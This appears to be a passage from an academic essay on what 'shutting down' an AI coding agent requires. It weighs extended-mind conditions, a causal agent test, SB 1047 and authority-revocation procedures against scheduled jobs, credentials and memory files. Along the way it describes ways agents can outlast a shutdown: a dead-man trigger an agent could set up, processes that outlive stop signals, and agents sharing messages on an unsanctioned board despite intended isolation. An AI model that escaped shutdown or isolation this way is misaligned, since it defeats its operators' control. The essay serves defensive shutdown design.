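| Sub-agent | Partly: trusted, but seldom consulted | Yes, if it has work left |
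| Human reviewer | No: slow, and seldom consulted | Only by approving a change that is already waiting |

An operator who stopped the agent's loop and then switched off everything that meets the conditions would shut down the memory file, the database and web search. The checkout would stop working, but the prices would still change at two in the morning.

### Parts that pass but can stay on

The shop can't switch off a public search engine and has no reason to, because the agent stops sending it queries once the loop ends. If the triviality argument were right, nearly every connected tool would meet the conditions, and an operator who used them to decide what to shut down would have to stop a large part of the Internet.

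The shop could switch off its database, but customers would suffer. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends that when a service has to continue while an agent stops, a trusted replacement take over first. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which one remote worker program serves two independent clients. Deleting the worker to stop one client's agent would also cancel the other client's valid work.

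This doesn't show that the conditions are the wrong test for what belongs to a mind, because a part of a mind need not be able to act by itself. Otto's notebook meets the conditions, even though it can't do anything while he is asleep.

### Parts that fail but keep working

Overlooking the scheduled job and the stored password is more dangerous. Both fail the conditions because the agent learns nothing from them, but the job can run after the agent stops, and the password lets other programs act with the agent's permissions.

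Lu gives an example in which the order of the shutdown steps matters. An agent could set up a program that starts a new task if the agent stops sending it a regular signal. Stopping the agent would then trigger the task, so the operator has to disable the program first.

Ordinary software can cause similar trouble without any such design. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the frameworks that developers use to build agents, found that a tool could complete an action after the framework had reported a cancelled run or a timeout. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that ran molecular simulations on a large computer. At first, stop signals reached an agent but not its simulation, which ran in a separate session. The developers changed their software to signal every program the agent had started. They also found the reverse problem, in which two agents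 stayed alive for about 16 and 24 minutes after their last replies because a background command was still waiting for input.

Credentials can outlast an agent in less obvious ways. In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside service. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a completed action, even though all three of the operator's observations are correct.

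These mismatches arise because the trust and accessibility conditions concern where an agent gets its beliefs, whereas shutting an agent down depends on what can act for it or restart it. For example, Otto's office key holds none of his beliefs, but anyone who wanted to keep him out of his office would have to take it from him.

A defender could extend the theory from beliefs to intentions, which on Drayson's view would need their own list of features. That list might require that the agent formed the plan and that the plan reliably leads to action, and the scheduled job would fit both requirements well. This would remove only part of the mismatch, because a password isn't an intention, and a faulty program on the code runner may do things the agent never intended.

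### Stores that let an agent resume

The conditions are most useful for the memory file. Suppose it contains the line "Payment page half moved to the new server; finish tonight," and an operator stops the agent because moving the page was a mistake. If somebody restarts the agent next week with the same file, the agent may read the line and continue the move.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the lasting agent by its identity, its memory and its own code. The model and the harness affect how it behaves, but a user can replace either and still have the same agent. By that definition, the coding agent would still exist after someone ended the loop and even changed the model, because its memory file and code would survive.

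Saved state can affect a restarted agent whether or not an operator accepts this definition. Lu requires a review of any saved state that the agent will use again, and the conditions could help the operator decide what to review first. A store that the agent consulted constantly and accepted without checking would probably influence it after a restart, and a planted entry there would do the most harm. The operator could review an old log that the agent never opened later.

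The conditions would exclude a backup of the memory file, though, because the agent never consults it. An operator who deleted the original but overlooked the backup would leave in place everything the agent needs to resume.

An agent can also use a store that another agent wrote to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during a test shared messages on an unsanctioned board, according to the outside evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shutting down the agent that wrote a message on such a board doesn't prevent other agents from using the message.

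### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find agents that doesn't depend on where they store information. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its way of choosing actions if those actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes where it intended 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

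0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, choosing right gives it only a 30 percent chance, and choosing left gives it 70 percent. A mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. The method also checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choice no longer affects where it ends up, since this shows that it was adapting because of the effects. A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on when the room got cold, even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room.

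We can apply the same test to the shop. Suppose the command that updates prices now deletes pages instead. The coding agent would stop using the command if it knew, but the scheduled job would still run it at two in the morning. The job therefore fails this test as well as the trust and accessibility conditions, yet it may be especially important to switch off because it can't adapt.

Kenton and colleagues offer a way around this. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat counts as an agent when taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, the coding agent would have written a different job if it had known what the command would do, so the job and the agent pass the test together. This gives an operator a reason to trace scheduled jobs back to their authors. But the same reasoning extends to the model's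 training, which an operator can't shut down from the shop.

The method can fail to separate agents that share a goal. When a robot and a human both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, the method assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. If the coding agent, its sub-agent and the human reviewer all wanted the same working website, the method might merge them too. Including the sub-agent would help the operator, but including the reviewer would not.

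The result also depends on how the investigator describes the system. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a detailed description of a system contains two agents, one that acts and one that advises it, while a coarser description of the same system contains only one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the method finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model includes extra variables for how each part responds to the others. Without them, the method finds no agent in essentially the same situation. The paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure of how far a system pursues a goal. Such a score may fit the idea of agency better, but an operator would still need to decide what to do about a scheduled job that scored close to zero.

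### Shutdown in law and engineering

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill archived by AGORA, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, any covered model that the developer controls, and all derivatives of it that the developer controls. The bill initially covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Derivatives included copies combined with other software. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill (Gibson Dunn, 2024).

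If the model behind the coding agent were covered, a full shutdown would make that model unavailable to every customer. This would stop the agent unless the harness could switch to another company's model. Because a shutdown can have such wide effects, the bill required developers to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill's definition of a full shutdown doesn't mention memory files, schedules or credentials. The nightly price update doesn't use the model, so it would continue.

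Zhu and Wang define shutdown by authority instead. It is complete when no protected action can any longer go ahead on the authority that the operator withdrew, and when the operator can account for every such action that a service accepted earlier. Their procedure works roughly like this:

1. The operator withdraws the agent's authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
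2. Each connected service sets up a barrier that rejects any later action under the old authority.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the barrier and what remains open, including messages on their way to other services.
4. A coordinator combines the reports and declares the shutdown complete, incomplete or impossible to determine.

Missing evidence never counts as success, even after a long wait. Other work may continue if it has an authority that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one. In a small set of tests without real outside services, a scheduled action still went through both when the operator only cancelled the task and when the operator withdrew the authority without setting up barriers. With the barriers in place, the action failed.

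For the coding agent, this procedure would deal with the scheduled job, the password and the sub-agent's remaining work without cutting off the checkout's access to the database. It is a much better guide to these parts than the trust and accessibility conditions. But it gives no reason to include the memory file, which carries no authority. If somebody later started the agent with new permissions, the unfinished plan for the payment page would still be in that file.

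Lu's "coordinated shutdown" covers both. A controller cancels the agent's running and pending tasks, including delegated work, disables its schedules and any saved instructions that could restart the work, and revokes its access. A separate verifier then looks for anything still running, and people review saved state before a restart. This depends on good records of what the agent started. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks, and it can't necessarily undo changes the agent has made to someone else's system. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) suggests that when a tool call can't be cancelled, the system should record how to compensate for its effects.

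### Boundaries for different purposes

These definitions place the boundary differently partly because they serve different purposes. Zhou and colleagues judged the boundary by its effect on performance. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about research on language models' mental abilities. A bare model may lack an ability that appears once a harness is added, so studies of the model and of the whole system can reach different answers without contradicting each other. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on the frame set by the choice of variables.

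Another purpose of drawing a boundary around an agent is to assign legal liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses how to tell AI agents apart for this purpose, and when an agent continues to exist. Because AI agents have little physical continuity, the paper favors an approach like psychological theories of personal identity, on which a person survives through her mental life. A court that took this approach might care more about the coding agent's memory file than about the server it ran on. An operator trying to prevent tonight's price update would care more about the server.

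An order to "shut down the agent" is incomplete unless it specifies what has to stop. Stopping the model could satisfy the California bill, but the agent, as *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* defines it, could remain intact and continue with another model. Withdrawing the agent's authority could end it under Zhu and Wang's definition while the model kept serving other customers.

A supporter of the extended mind needn't conclude that the boundary of a mind also changes with somebody's purpose. Clark and Chalmers asked where Otto's beliefs are, and the answer doesn't have to change when somebody wants to stop him from acting on them.
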